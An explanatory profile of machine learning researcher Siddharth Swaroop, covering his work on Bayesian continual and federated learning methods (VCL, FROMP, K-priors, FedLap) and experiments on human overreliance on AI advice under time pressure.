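# Siddharth Swaroop on continual learning, human-AI interaction and technical AI governance

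## Swaroop's career and Bayesian continual learning

Siddharth Swaroop is a machine learning researcher who has worked on the mathematics of updating neural networks, experiments on how people use AI advice, and papers on who should be held responsible when AI agents cause harm. A neural network is a program whose outputs depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, and standard methods are designed for cases where all the examples are available together. Swaroop's doctoral research dealt with cases where they are not, either because data arrive in stages and the old data are no longer available, or because several holders each keep their own data. The research uses a Bayesian approach throughout, treating the weights as uncertain and updating a probability distribution over them as data arrive.

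Swaroop earned a master's degree in engineering at the University of Cambridge in 2017 and stayed on for a PhD. According to Swaroop's *Curriculum Vitae*, the PhD ran from 2017 to 2022 under Richard Turner, with Carl Rasmussen as adviser, and the thesis was "Probabilistic Continual Learning using Neural Networks". In April 2019 and February 2020, Swaroop spent three weeks with Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan's Bayesian inference team at RIKEN, a research institute in Japan, and Khan became a regular co-author. In July 2022 Swaroop moved to Harvard as a postdoctoral fellow with Finale Doshi-Velez, whose Data to Actionable Knowledge Lab works on human-AI interaction and AI regulation as well as Bayesian modelling. Studies of people using AI advice first appear in Swaroop's publication list in 2023, and papers on liability for AI agents first appear in late 2024.

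Swaroop's Harvard post has probably ended. His homepage still listed it in January 2026, but the latest news item there was from May 2025. *Federated ADMM from Bayesian Duality* (Möllenhoff, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2025), which has Swaroop as joint first author, lists him at University College London. ML Anthology's *Swaroop, Siddharth* page places that paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

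On the homepage, Swaroop describes a single focus with two parts, "understanding and adapting knowledge in machine learning models". The first part is designing more efficient methods, with a probabilistic framework that unifies different ways of adapting a trained model. The second is the human and social impact of adapting models, which includes fitting AI systems to different users and translating AI policies into technical requirements. This description is Swaroop's alone, but nearly all the research apart from the thesis has co-authors who share its claims.

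### Posteriors that become priors

Continual learning means training a model on tasks that arrive one after another, with little or no access to earlier data. Suppose a network learns to tell handwritten zeros from ones and then receives only twos and threes. Ordinary training adjusts every weight to lower the error on the new digits, without protecting the weights the first skill depended on, so that skill decays, often badly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Retraining on all the data would prevent it, but the old data may be too large to revisit, or privacy rules may forbid keeping them. Freezing the weights would also prevent it, but then the network couldn't learn anything new.

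Bayes' rule offers a way between the two. Before seeing any data, the modeller writes down a prior, a probability distribution over the weights. After the data, the rule gives a posterior, which concentrates on the weight settings that explain those data well. Write θ for the weights and D₁, D₂ and so on for the datasets. If the datasets are independent of one another once the weights are fixed, then

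p(θ | D₁, …, Dₜ) ∝ p(θ | D₁, …, Dₜ₋₁) × p(Dₜ | θ).

The first factor on the right is the posterior after the previous task, which serves as the prior for the new one. The second is the likelihood, the probability of the new data given the weights. The old data are not needed again because the posterior already contains the information they provided.

For a neural network nobody can compute that posterior exactly. Variational inference replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, where "closest" means having the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, put the two ideas together for neural networks. Turner was among the authors; Swaroop, who began the PhD that October, was not. Their simple family gives every weight its own bell curve,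 independent of all the others, so that the computer stores a mean and a variance for each weight. On task t, variational continual learning (VCL) picks the distribution qₜ that maximises

Lₜ(qₜ) = Σₙ E[log p(yₙ | θ, xₙ)] − KL(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the new examples, xₙ is an input, yₙ its correct label, and E is an average over weights drawn from qₜ. The first term rewards fitting the new task. The second charges for every departure from the distribution that the last task left behind.

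VCL depends on penalising changes to some weights more than others. For a weight with an old mean m and an old standard deviation s, moving the mean to a new value μ adds (μ − m)² / 2s² to the KL term. If s is 0.1 after the old tasks, a shift of 0.2 adds 2. If s is 1, the same shift adds only 0.02. Training therefore mostly changes weights that mattered little to earlier tasks. Other methods, such as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence (SI), also penalise changes to important weights, but they estimate importance separately and attach it to a single best setting of the weights. In VCL, a weight's importance is its inverse variance, which training updates along with the mean.

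But each step is an approximation built on the previous one. Nguyen and colleagues saw that errors could accumulate over many tasks until the model forgot earlier ones. To guard against this, they added an optional coreset, a small sample of old examples on which the model trains again just before use. This relaxes the strictest version of the problem, in which no old data are kept.

### What longer training changed

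Swaroop's first contribution to this line of work was to show that VCL could perform better than earlier results had suggested. A version of the work appeared at a 2018 workshop. The fuller paper, *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (Swaroop, Bui and colleagues, 2019), made three changes to the training without changing the objective. The most important change was to train for much longer. Earlier runs had ended too soon, because progress on this objective can be so slow that it appears to have stopped.

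The other two changes sped up convergence. One was to start every task with small random means (around 0.1) and small variances (around 0.001). The other was the local reparameterisation trick, which draws a random value for the total input to each hidden unit instead of for each weight. This total also follows a bell curve, and drawing it directly makes the training signal less noisy. It is unclear who should get credit for adding the trick, because Swaroop, Bui and colleagues present it as an addition, but Nguyen and colleagues had already written that they used it. The question matters little, since longer training was described as the crucial change.

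Both test problems come from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Split MNIST has five tasks in sequence, each a choice between two digits: 0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on up to 8 or 9. With one hidden layer of 200 units and 600 passes through the data, average accuracy after the last task rose from 97.0% to 98.5%, plus or minus 0.4 points over ten runs. Adding a coreset of 40 images per task gave 98.2%, slightly below the original method's 98.4% with a coreset, so the stored images no longer helped on this problem. SI was still slightly more accurate, at 98.9%, though the gap is no wider than the spread between runs. EWC's accuracy was 63.1%.

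In permuted MNIST every task is the full ten-digit problem, but with the pixels shuffled in a fixed order that differs from task to task. Here the network had two hidden layers of 100 units, and training took 800 passes. After ten tasks the average was 93%, up from 90%. The same network trained on all the data together reaches 97%, which is the ceiling for this model and this kind of inference, so the changes closed a little under half the gap. Several rivals scored higher, as the comparison that Swaroop, Bui and colleagues compiled from other papers makes plain:

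| Method on ten permuted tasks | Units in each of two hidden layers | Final average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VCL, original | 100 | 90% |
| VCL, improved | 100 | 93% |
| VCL, improved, with 200 stored images per task | 100 | 94.6% |
| Kronecker-factored Laplace | 100 | 96% |
| EWC | 100 | 84% |
| EWC | 2,000 | 97% |
| SI | 100 | 86% |
| SI | 2,000 | 97% |
| Continual learning via neural pruning | 2,000 | 98.4% |

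The network sizes in the middle column affect the comparison in the last. EWC and SI beat VCL when they have twenty times as many units per layer, but do worse than VCL at equal size. Only the Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation beats VCL at equal size. It is also roughly Bayesian, but it represents how weights vary together, which VCL's independent bell curves cannot do. Swaroop, Bui and colleagues acknowledged that it performed better and suggested structured distributions of this kind for later work.

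They also warned that Permuted MNIST is mainly a test of network capacity. The first task already contains all ten digits, so a network has nothing more to learn about digits from later tasks and needs only enough capacity to unshuffle the pixels in another way. A table that mixes network sizes therefore ranks the sizes as much as the methods. Widening the first hidden layer from 100 units to 250 raised VCL's accuracy to 95.5%. They advised keeping networks small (100 or 256 units in each of two layers) and using at least ten tasks.

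### Why most of the network goes quiet

The 2019 paper's more surprising finding was that, in networks trained on split MNIST, about one of the 200 hidden units was active for each task. The rest had input weights close to the original prior and output weights held near zero, and deleting all of them did not change the predictions.

The objective gives a reason to switch hidden units off. A hidden unit in this network has 784 input weights, one per pixel, and only two output weights for a given task. Input weights that stay at their prior add nothing to the KL term, but they feed random noise forward, so the output weights must shrink almost to zero to keep that noise out of the prediction. Shrinking two output weights from a standard deviation of 1 to 0.01 adds roughly 8 to the KL term. That is about 0.01 per input weight, and an input weight that contributes to the prediction will usually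 add more. Unless the unit improves the fit enough to offset the difference, the optimum is to switch it off. Swaroop, Bui and colleagues offered this trade-off as an intuition and left the mathematical account for later.

They leaned towards seeing the unused units as a benefit for continual learning, because those units remain free for future tasks and the used ones can be reused. The unit the network had learned for telling 2 from 3 took on non-zero output weights again when the task was 6 or 7, a small example of old knowledge helping with a new problem. Its input weights also shifted slightly, which could have improved the old task, but accuracy there did not change. On permuted MNIST, 11 of the 100 units in the second layer stayed active, and their output weights did not change from task to task, so the earlier weights were evidently undoing the permutations while the top of the network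 went on recognising digits.

However, the case for "feature" rests on easy problems. When one unit per task is enough for 98.5% accuracy, discarding units does no visible harm. A harder task might need the capacity that the KL term discourages the network from using, and these experiments could not detect that. Swaroop's later continual learning papers with Khan instead penalised changes in the network's outputs on a few remembered examples.

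### The same update for data with several holders

The recursion from task to task has a close relative. In federated learning, one model learns from data that stay with several separate holders, such as hospitals that may not share patient records. A University of Cambridge profile from the PhD years names continual and federated learning side by side as the uses to which Swaroop put Bayesian neural networks, and the mathematics explains the pairing. With K holders the posterior is

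p(w | D₁, …, D_K) ∝ p₀(w) × t₁(w) × … × t_K(w),

where w stands for the weights, p₀ is the prior and tₖ is the likelihood of holder k's data. Multiplication does not care whether the factors come from successive months or from different hospitals.

Partitioned variational inference (PVI), which Swaroop developed with Thang Bui, Cuong Nguyen and Turner in 2018 and with a larger Cambridge group in 2022, approximates the product iteratively. The server keeps an approximate posterior q and sends it to the holders. Each holder keeps a "site", its current approximation to its own factor tₖ. The holder fits a new local distribution to its data, dividing out its old site so that the data are not counted twice and applying a KL penalty for moving away from q. It then multiplies its site by the ratio of the local distribution to q, and the server multiplies the prior by all the sites to get a new q.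 If a holder's site starts out flat, its first update uses exactly the VCL objective. The server can later return to a holder and correct an early approximation, whereas in continual learning each dataset is processed only once.

A site summarizes somebody's records and may leak information about them, so the scheme is not private even though the data stay local. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what others see, usually by capping each record's influence and adding random noise. A University of Cambridge profile mentions Swaroop's interest in combining it with Bayesian algorithms. Swaroop had co-supervised the master's projects of Mrinank Sharma and Michael Hutchinson, and published a first workshop paper on this with them in 2019. *Differentially Private Partitioned Variational Inference*, led by Mikko Heikkilä, followed in 2023.

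Most federated learning methods do not use posteriors. One popular family is based on the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), an optimisation technique from the 1970s. Each holder trains its own weights wₖ under the constraint that they must end up equal to the shared weights W. A "dual variable" vₖ enforces this constraint by accumulating the difference between wₖ and W. Once the procedure converges, vₖ equals minus the gradient of the holder's own loss (its training error), so it cancels the pull that the holder's data still exert on the shared model. Simpler methods without dual variables, such as federated averaging, do not guarantee that the holders' weights will eventually agree.

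Swaroop, Khan and Doshi-Velez (2025), in *Connecting Federated ADMM to Bayes*, presented at ICLR, showed that PVI's sites play the part of these dual variables. They restricted every distribution to a bell curve with the same fixed width in all directions, set by a constant δ. A site then reduces to exp(δvₖᵀw), so one vector vₖ describes it completely. Replacing the average over weights with the value at the mean gives a method they called FedLap, which they set against ADMM line by line. Here ℓₖ is the holder's total loss, ℓ̄ₖ its loss per example, and α and ρ are step sizes:

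| Step | ADMM | FedLap |
|---|---|---|
| Holder fits its weights | minimise ℓ̄ₖ(w) + vₖᵀw + (α/2)‖w − W‖² | minimise ℓₖ(w) + δvₖᵀw + (δ/2)‖w − W‖² |
| Holder updates its dual variable | vₖ ← vₖ + α(wₖ − W) | vₖ ← vₖ + ρ(wₖ − W) |
| Server updates the shared weights | W ← average of wₖ + vₖ/α | W ← sum of the vₖ |

In their experiments, FedLap performed as well as FedDyn, the best of the ADMM methods they tested, with the same computation and communication. FedLap's main appeal is that the Bayesian reading makes it easy to modify. For example, letting the width of the bell curve vary produces a second dual variable that tracks how certain each holder is about each weight, so holders with informative data have more influence.

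The match breaks down in the bottom row of the table, where the ADMM server uses the holders' weights directly and FedLap's does not. Möllenhoff and colleagues, including all three of the earlier paper's authors, acknowledged that it had not derived ADMM from Bayesian inference, and they supplied the missing step. They replaced ordinary gradients with natural gradients, which measure a step by how much it changes the distribution rather than how far it moves the parameters, and they added a KL term between the server's distribution and each holder's. The resulting method reduces exactly to classical ADMM when the bell curves have a fixed width. With full bell curves that allow for correlations between weights, it solves quadratic problems in a single round of communication, which classical ADMM does not. A version that needs less computation, with a separate variance for each weight, improved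 accuracy by up to 7% over existing federated methods when ten holders with dissimilar data trained an image classifier, without increasing the running time.

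## Updating a trained model from a few remembered examples

VCL, EWC and SI all protect old skills through weight regularisation, which penalises changes to important weights. But weights matter only through the predictions they produce. In the PhD thesis *Probabilistic Continual Learning using Neural Networks* (2022), Swaroop argued for protecting the predictions directly.

Two very different sets of weights can give identical predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes many weights but not the output. A small change to one weight, however, can change the predicted class of an image. A weight penalty may therefore be large for a harmless change and small for a damaging one. In *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020), Pan, Swaroop and colleagues found that this made VCL erratic even on a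 toy problem, in which a small network sorted points on a plane into two classes over five tasks. VCL averaged 68% accuracy on the training data. Storing some old data points raised the average to 92%, but with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs. A network trained on all the data at once reached 99.7%.

Functional regularisation penalises changed outputs instead. Its simplest version adds the following to the loss on the new task:

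δ Σᵢ (fᵢ(w) − fᵢ(w_old))²,

where fᵢ(w) is the network's output for past input i, δ sets the strength, and the sum runs over all past inputs. The weights may then move freely as long as the old outputs stay put. However, somebody has to keep all the old data, and every pass through the penalty has to compute the outputs and their derivatives at every old input. That is roughly the work that continual learning is meant to avoid. Earlier methods cut the cost by using only a subset of inputs, but Pan and colleagues noted that these did not consistently beat weight regularisation.

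### Choosing what to remember

The 2020 paper, with Pan and Swaroop as joint first authors, introduced Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past (FROMP). FROMP keeps a few examples from each task and penalises changes to the network's outputs on only those examples. To choose and weight the examples, it first converts the trained network into a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The mean of the Gaussian process gives the expected output at each input, and its kernel describes how the outputs at any two inputs vary together.

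The conversion uses a technique that Khan and others had published in 2019. It places a bell curve over the weights, centred on their trained values, and treats the network as linear in its weights near that centre. The mean of the resulting process is the network's own prediction. For a binary classifier the kernel is

K(x, x′) = Λ(x) J(x) Σ J(x′)ᵀ Λ(x′),

where J(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, Σ is the covariance of the bell curve, and Λ(x) is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output.

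FROMP then ranks the examples by Λ. In a linear model, examples with a higher Λ have more influence on the solution. For a binary classifier that assigns probability p to one class, Λ equals p(1 − p). An example at p = 0.5 scores 0.25, while one at p = 0.99 scores about 0.01, so examples near the decision boundary rank highest. Computing the ranking takes only one forward pass through the task's data. FROMP keeps the top few examples as the "memorable past" and can discard the rest.

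On the next task, training minimises

N ℓ̄ₜ(w) + (τ/2) Σₛ [mₛ(w) − mₛ(w_old)]ᵀ Kₛ⁻¹ [mₛ(w) − mₛ(w_old)].

The first term is the total loss on the new data. In the second, mₛ(w) lists the current predictions on the examples stored from earlier task s, Kₛ is the old kernel for those examples, and τ sets the term's strength. The inverse kernel penalises a change in prediction more where the old network had little uncertainty, and it accounts for examples whose predictions tend to move together. The kernel matrix has one row per stored example, at most 200 in these experiments, whereas modelling correlations between all the weights would take an enormous matrix. Pan and colleagues still needed five approximations, including one that ignores correlations between tasks, to reduce the computation in training.

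They tested FROMP on the two MNIST problems and on Split CIFAR, a harder sequence of six photograph-classification tasks, each with ten new classes. FROMP stored 200 examples per task on permuted MNIST and Split CIFAR, and 40 on split MNIST. The table gives average accuracy after the last task.

| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 84% | 63.1% | 71.6% |
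| SI | 86% | 98.9% | 73.5% |
| VCL with randomly stored examples | 94.6% | 98.2% | 67.4% |
| FROMP without the kernel | 94.6% | 98.7% | 75.6% |
| FROMP | 94.9% | 99.0% | 76.2% |
| A separate network for each task | – | – | 73.6% |
| One network trained on all tasks together | – | – | 78.1% |

FROMP's gains over VCL on MNIST are small, and EWC and SI work with less information because they keep no old examples. The Split CIFAR results are stronger evidence for FROMP. None of the three older methods beat training a separate network for each task, while FROMP closed more than half the gap between separate and joint training.

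FROMP's advantage over EWC on Split CIFAR came from learning new tasks better. It learned each new task 6.1 points better than a network trained on that task alone, against 0.2 points for EWC. Penalising changes to the network's outputs seems to have left it freer to build on what it had already learned. The two methods forgot similar amounts. Between first learning a task and finishing the sequence, FROMP lost 2.6 points of accuracy on average and EWC lost 2.3, a difference well within the spread between runs.

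Choosing examples carefully mattered most when few were stored. With ten examples per task on Split CIFAR, FROMP reached 70% accuracy, against 45% for the same method with randomly chosen examples. On permuted MNIST with 200 examples, random choice did about as well. The kernel raised accuracy from 87.9% to 94.6% on permuted MNIST with random examples, but made no significant difference on Split CIFAR.

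### Rebuilding the old gradient

Swaroop's thesis describes an image classifier for autonomous vehicles, trained on a million pictures, that must now also learn from a thousand pictures of electric scooters. Ideally, training on the new thousand would give the same model as retraining on all 1,001,000. FROMP does not guarantee this, and Swaroop showed that it is inexact even for generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, whose predictions depend on a weighted sum of fixed features.

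Khan and Swaroop (2021), in *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors*, designed a penalty that is exact for these models. They started from the fact that gradient-based training uses only the slope of its objective. If a penalty has the same gradient as the old objective at every setting of the weights, it can replace the old objective without changing the answer. Their penalty, the K-prior, is

K(w) = Σᵢ ℓ(pᵢ(w*), pᵢ(w)) + (δ/2)‖w − w*‖²,

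where w* stands for the old weights, pᵢ(w) for the prediction at remembered input i, and ℓ for the loss. The first term is the ordinary training loss with the old model's predictions in place of the true labels. The second is the ordinary penalty on large weights, re-centred on w* instead of zero. The K-prior thus combines functional and weight regularisation.

Adding data is only one of the changes it can handle:

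| Change to the model | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| Add example j | ℓⱼ(w) + K(w) |
| Remove example k | −ℓₖ(w) + K(w) |
| Change the regulariser's strength from δ to γ | the output term of K, plus (γ/2)‖w‖² − δwᵀw* |
| Change the architecture | the output term of K alone |

In the last row, the old weights have no counterpart in the new network, so the weight term drops out. If all past inputs are used, the remaining objective is a form of knowledge distillation, a standard way of training a small network to imitate a larger one.

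For a generalised linear model with features φᵢ, the gradient of the K-prior is

∇K(w) = Σᵢ φᵢ[pᵢ(w) − pᵢ(w*)] + δ(w − w*).

Adding and subtracting the true labels yᵢ turns this into

∇K(w) = {Σᵢ φᵢ[pᵢ(w) − yᵢ] + δw} − {Σᵢ φᵢ[pᵢ(w*) − yᵢ] + δw*}.

If the memory holds every past input, the first bracket is the gradient of the old objective at w. The second is the same gradient at w*, which is zero because the old training ended at a minimum. The K-prior therefore reproduces the old gradient exactly, without using the old labels.

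A made-up example with one weight shows the effect. Suppose the model predicts the same number w for every example, the loss is half the squared error, the regulariser is w²/2, and the data are 2 and 4. The total slope is (w − 2) + (w − 4) + w, which is zero at w = 2. Now a third value, 7, arrives:

| Method | Condition at the minimum | New w |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on 2, 4 and 7 | (w − 2) + (w − 4) + w + (w − 7) = 0 | 3.25 |
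| K-prior with both past inputs | 3(w − 2) + (w − 7) = 0 | 3.25 |
| K-prior with one past input | 2(w − 2) + (w − 7) = 0 | 3.67 |
| Weight penalty alone | (w − 2) + (w − 7) = 0 | 4.5 |

The full K-prior pulls towards the old answer with a strength of three: one from each of the two past inputs and one from the regulariser. Each forgotten input reduces that strength by one, so the new value gets too much weight.

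Keeping every past input would save little work, but forgetting some introduces an error in the gradient. This error is the sum of φᵢ[pᵢ(w) − pᵢ(w*)] over the forgotten inputs, so leaving out an input does no harm if the update would not have changed its prediction. Nobody knows in advance which predictions will change, so Khan and Swaroop kept the inputs whose predictions are most sensitive to a change in the weighted sum. For a binary classifier, this sensitivity is again p(1 − p), which gives a second reason to rank inputs as FROMP does.

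If each sensitivity is frozen at its old value, the K-prior becomes a quadratic weight penalty of the kind that EWC approximates. Such a penalty doesn't account for how the sensitivities change as the model is updated. In Khan and Swaroop's experiments, these penalties did fairly well when the new data resembled the old, but worse when the new data consisted of all the images of a digit the model had never seen.

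Their main demonstration trained a network with 100 hidden units to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, using the 7,291 small training images in the USPS dataset. The four changes were adding every 9, removing every 8, strengthening the regulariser, and compressing a network from two hidden layers to one. K-priors came close to full retraining with only 2–5% of the past data. Replay, which trains on stored examples with their true labels, did worse with the same examples. The old model's predictions carry more information than the labels, which give only an image's class. A prediction of 0.6, for example, also shows that the image was ambiguous.

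K-priors also trained faster. After the change of regulariser, full retraining needed 2.7 million backward passes (one per example per update) to reach 97% accuracy, and a K-prior with 10% of the data needed 54,000. Replay with the same 10% failed to reach 97% on three of the four tasks.

The paper's contribution statement credits Khan with the general principle of adaptation and Swaroop with all the experiments. Swaroop also derived a first version of the exactness theorem, with some help from Khan.

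### Where exactness ends

The proof depends on the features φᵢ staying fixed. In a deep network, the corresponding quantity is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, which changes as the weights change. The second bracket therefore no longer vanishes, even with every past input in memory. The remainder depends on the old model's residuals, the differences between its predictions and the true labels, so the old model's mistakes affect the update.

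Khan and Swaroop thought the leftover term might help. It pushes the new model away from examples that the old one fitted badly, which might explain why distilled networks sometimes outperform networks trained from scratch. But their results on larger problems were weaker. When they added the last tenth of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, the basic K-prior did better than replay but clearly worse than full retraining, even with half the past data in memory. Softening the predictions, a technique borrowed from distillation, narrowed the gap.

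Privacy rules can also limit the use of FROMP because it stores real examples, as Pan and colleagues acknowledged. K-priors could partly avoid this problem, because their penalty needs no labels and its inputs can be artificial. In principle, a few artificial inputs could reproduce the old gradient exactly for a generalised linear model. However, Khan and Swaroop's method for finding and weighting those inputs needs all the past inputs. They presented it as a theoretical limit and stored real examples in their experiments.

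Daxberger, Swaroop and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Continual Learning by Accurate Gradient Reconstructions of the past*, treated the leftover term as an error to correct. Their method combines EWC's penalty on the weights, a functional penalty on the outputs, and replay with true labels. The leftover term depends on residuals, which can't be computed without the labels, and only replay provides those.

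Daxberger and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-1000, about 1.2 million photographs split into ten tasks of 100 classes each. Khan (2024) presented the results in a conference talk, *How to Build Machines That Adapt Quickly*. With the output penalty alone, accuracy improved as the memory grew to 3.8% of the data, then began to decline. They suspected that each extra stored example added to the accumulated error. With all three penalties, accuracy reached 78% at a memory of 7.5%, which is more than 80% of the accuracy achieved by training on all the data. Pan and colleagues had asked in 2020 whether their approach would work on ImageNet, and it appears that penalising outputs is not enough by itself.

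A better penalty may still not prevent the "stability gap" described in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), in which accuracy on old tasks drops sharply when a new task begins and then often recovers. The paper's preliminary experiments indicated that better replay or regularisation could not remove the gap, and it called for changes to the optimisation procedure as well as the objective. The K-prior's formula suggests why. Its gradient is zero at the old weights, so the first training step follows only the new data. Even an exact K-prior guarantees only where training ends, so it may not protect a model that is in use during training.

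### From K-priors to language models

Khan (2025), in *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, placed K-priors inside a broader Bayesian theory. Swaroop was not an author, though Khan thanked him for discussions. The theory starts from the errors that VCL's approximations pass from task to task, and Khan derived the term that removes them. The exact update minimises

E[ℓₜ₊₁] + KL(q ‖ qₜ) + Σᵢ E[ℓᵢ − ℓ̂ᵢ],

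where the averages E are over the new distribution q, ℓᵢ is the true loss on past example i (with the regulariser counted as one more term), and ℓ̂ᵢ is the approximation to that loss contained in the old posterior qₜ. The first two terms are VCL. The third corrects the old approximations, and the better they were, the less it has to do. For linear regression with a full bell curve it vanishes. With bell curves of fixed width and a linear model, the whole penalty reduces to the K-prior.

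For neural networks, Khan's formula splits the correction into a penalty on changed predictions and an error that grows with the old model's residuals. Khan therefore suggested replaying the examples with high residuals and only matching predictions on the others. FROMP ranks examples by closeness to the decision boundary, so its memory can miss the old model's most confident mistakes, which have high residuals. If the old model gave a probability of 0.99 to the wrong class, the example's residual is close to the maximum, but it scores only about 0.01 on FROMP's ranking. Khan left open the general question of what to remember, since the best choice depends on future data.

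There is little evidence on large language models. Khan wrote in a 2025 paper that the most trusted way to change what such a model knows was still to retrain the whole system, which is too expensive for fixing everyday mistakes. The paper's argument is theoretical and includes no experiment in which a language model learns from a few remembered examples. The closest results concern model merging, which combines the weights of separately fine-tuned models. In the 2024 talk, Khan presented work with Nico Daheim and others on RoBERTa, a language model far smaller than current chatbots. Merging rules that reduced the mismatch between old and new gradients also brought test error closer to that of full retraining. This supports the principle behind K-priors, but merging stores no examples, so it is weak evidence on whether a small memory could represent a language model's training data. Daxberger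 and colleagues tested their combined penalty on an ImageNet network with about 11 million weights, while large language models have billions.

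## AI advice under time pressure and the problem of overreliance

At Harvard, Swaroop also studied how to adapt an AI system's advice to the person receiving it. The experiments began with the question of whether the system should show its recommendation at once or only after the person has given an answer, when that person has to decide quickly, as a doctor in an emergency room does.

Showing the AI's advice at once (AI-before) saves time, but the person may accept it without checking. Asking for the person's own answer first (AI-after) makes them think about the problem, which earlier studies found reduces overreliance. Overreliance is how often a person gives the AI's answer when that answer is wrong or suboptimal. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these behaviours, describes appropriate reliance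 as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. The usual goal is human-AI complementarity, in which a person with AI advice is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone.

### Treating aliens against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked crowd workers to play doctors prescribing medicine to fictional aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules for choosing a medicine. One alien, for example, had thirst, vomiting, bloating, migraine and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog implied low blood pressure, and tranquilizers treated the combination of migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. Vitamins were also valid, but they accounted for three of the observed symptoms instead of four. The best medicine scored 1, a valid but suboptimal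 one 0.5, and a wrong one 0.

The AI was simulated, so the researchers could fix its accuracy at 0.70. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a suboptimal one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It explained its recommendations by naming an intermediate symptom, such as the low blood pressure above. Participants had no AI, AI-before, AI-after, or a random mix of the three. To create time pressure, the researchers displayed one timer for the whole session and another suggesting 60 seconds per alien, which participants could overrun without penalty.

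The overreliance figures for AI-before may overstate how much people relied on the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's own first answer agrees with the AI's, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. AI-before records no first answer, so someone who would have settled for vitamins unaided counts as overreliant if the AI also suggested vitamins.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers. Swaroop and colleagues predicted that time pressure would increase overreliance on AI-before, but the rate rose only from 0.51 to 0.56, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The design may have hidden an effect, because people who started without timers worked more slowly in the first block, but after a timed block they kept up the faster pace without timers. Many of the untimed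 answers therefore came from people still working as if under pressure.

The second experiment avoided this by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute block, either with timers throughout or without them.

| Assistance | Accuracy, no pressure | Seconds per alien | Overreliance | Accuracy, pressure | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
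| AI-before | 0.77 | 76 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 41 | 0.59 |
| AI-after | 0.79 | 79 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 55 | 0.44 |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 76 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 54 | 0.44 |

This time, overreliance on AI-before rose as predicted, from 0.41 to 0.59 (p = 0.008). Without timers, the three kinds of AI assistance did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed or overreliance. With timers, AI-before was significantly faster than the other two, and accuracy was still similar.

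The large rise in overreliance reduced accuracy only slightly because the AI was wrong or suboptimal on only 40% of questions. A rise of 0.18 therefore affects about 7% of all answers, and half of those still earn partial credit. The effect on speed was larger. At the average speeds in the table, a 20-minute shift would cover about 29 aliens with AI-before and 22 with AI-after, for roughly 22 and 17 points. That favours AI-before if every alien counts equally and a mistake is no worse than a missed patient, but neither assumption is safe in an emergency room.

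The mixed condition is relevant to whether a system should vary its assistance. Earlier research had found a scarcity effect, in which people rely more on advice when they see it less often. Without time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues also found that people overrelied on AI-before more when it was part of a mix than when they saw it every time. They found no such difference under time pressure, perhaps because overreliance was already high.

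Haduong and Smith (2024) found similar effects of pressure on a different task in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They had 302 crowd workers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Everyone answered first and then saw the AI's advice, which was wrong on half of the 24 reviews. In the timed condition, only correct decisions made within 30 seconds earned a bonus. When the advice came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, the time limit made people significantly worse both at adopting correct advice and at rejecting incorrect advice. Haduong and Smith attributed this to rushing. Their results suggest that asking people to answer first does not fully protect them when they are short of time.

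### Who does better than the AI

In every AI condition of the second experiment, average accuracy was higher than both the AI's 0.70 and the average for people working alone, a result called complementarity. Swaroop and colleagues then split the participants in half by how much they overrelied on the AI, to see which people accounted for this result. The half who overrelied less ("not-overreliers") achieved complementarity with every kind of assistance, with and without timers, while the other half ("overreliers") did not achieve it with any.

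Part of this result follows from the definitions. When the AI recommends the best medicine, it scores 1 and nobody can beat it. On the remaining 40% of questions, a person can beat it only by giving a different answer. Overreliance means giving the AI's answer on those questions, so a person who always did so could at best equal the AI. Sorting people by overreliance therefore partly sorts them by whether they beat the AI. Schoeffer (2025) makes the related general point that research on AI advice should distinguish reliance behaviour from decision quality.

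The split could have come out differently, since people who reject bad advice might also reject good advice and lose points there. To partly address the circularity, Swaroop and colleagues classified people by their first ten minutes and measured accuracy in the second ten. The pattern held, except that not-overreliers using AI-before without timers were only marginally better than people without AI (p = 0.06). Because the two halves contained different questions, this is evidence of a tendency that lasts through a session. It does not show that overreliance causes the difference in accuracy. The split could instead reflect skill or effort, since someone who is good at logic puzzles will both spot bad advice and score well.

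The proposal was to adapt the timing of the advice to the person and the question. Under time pressure, overreliers in the mixed condition scored 55% on hard questions with AI-before and 70% with AI-after. On easy questions, AI-after only slowed them down. Not-overreliers did about as well on hard questions with AI-before as with AI-after, and they were faster. A system might therefore make overreliers answer first when a question is hard and show everyone else the advice immediately. This analysis was exploratory, and the 15-point gain probably rests on about two dozen people.

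The paper also reports correlations linking overreliance to response time and personality, but they cannot be used as evidence because the r and p values are inconsistent. For example, a correlation of −0.04 in a sample of that size cannot have a p-value of 0.0008.

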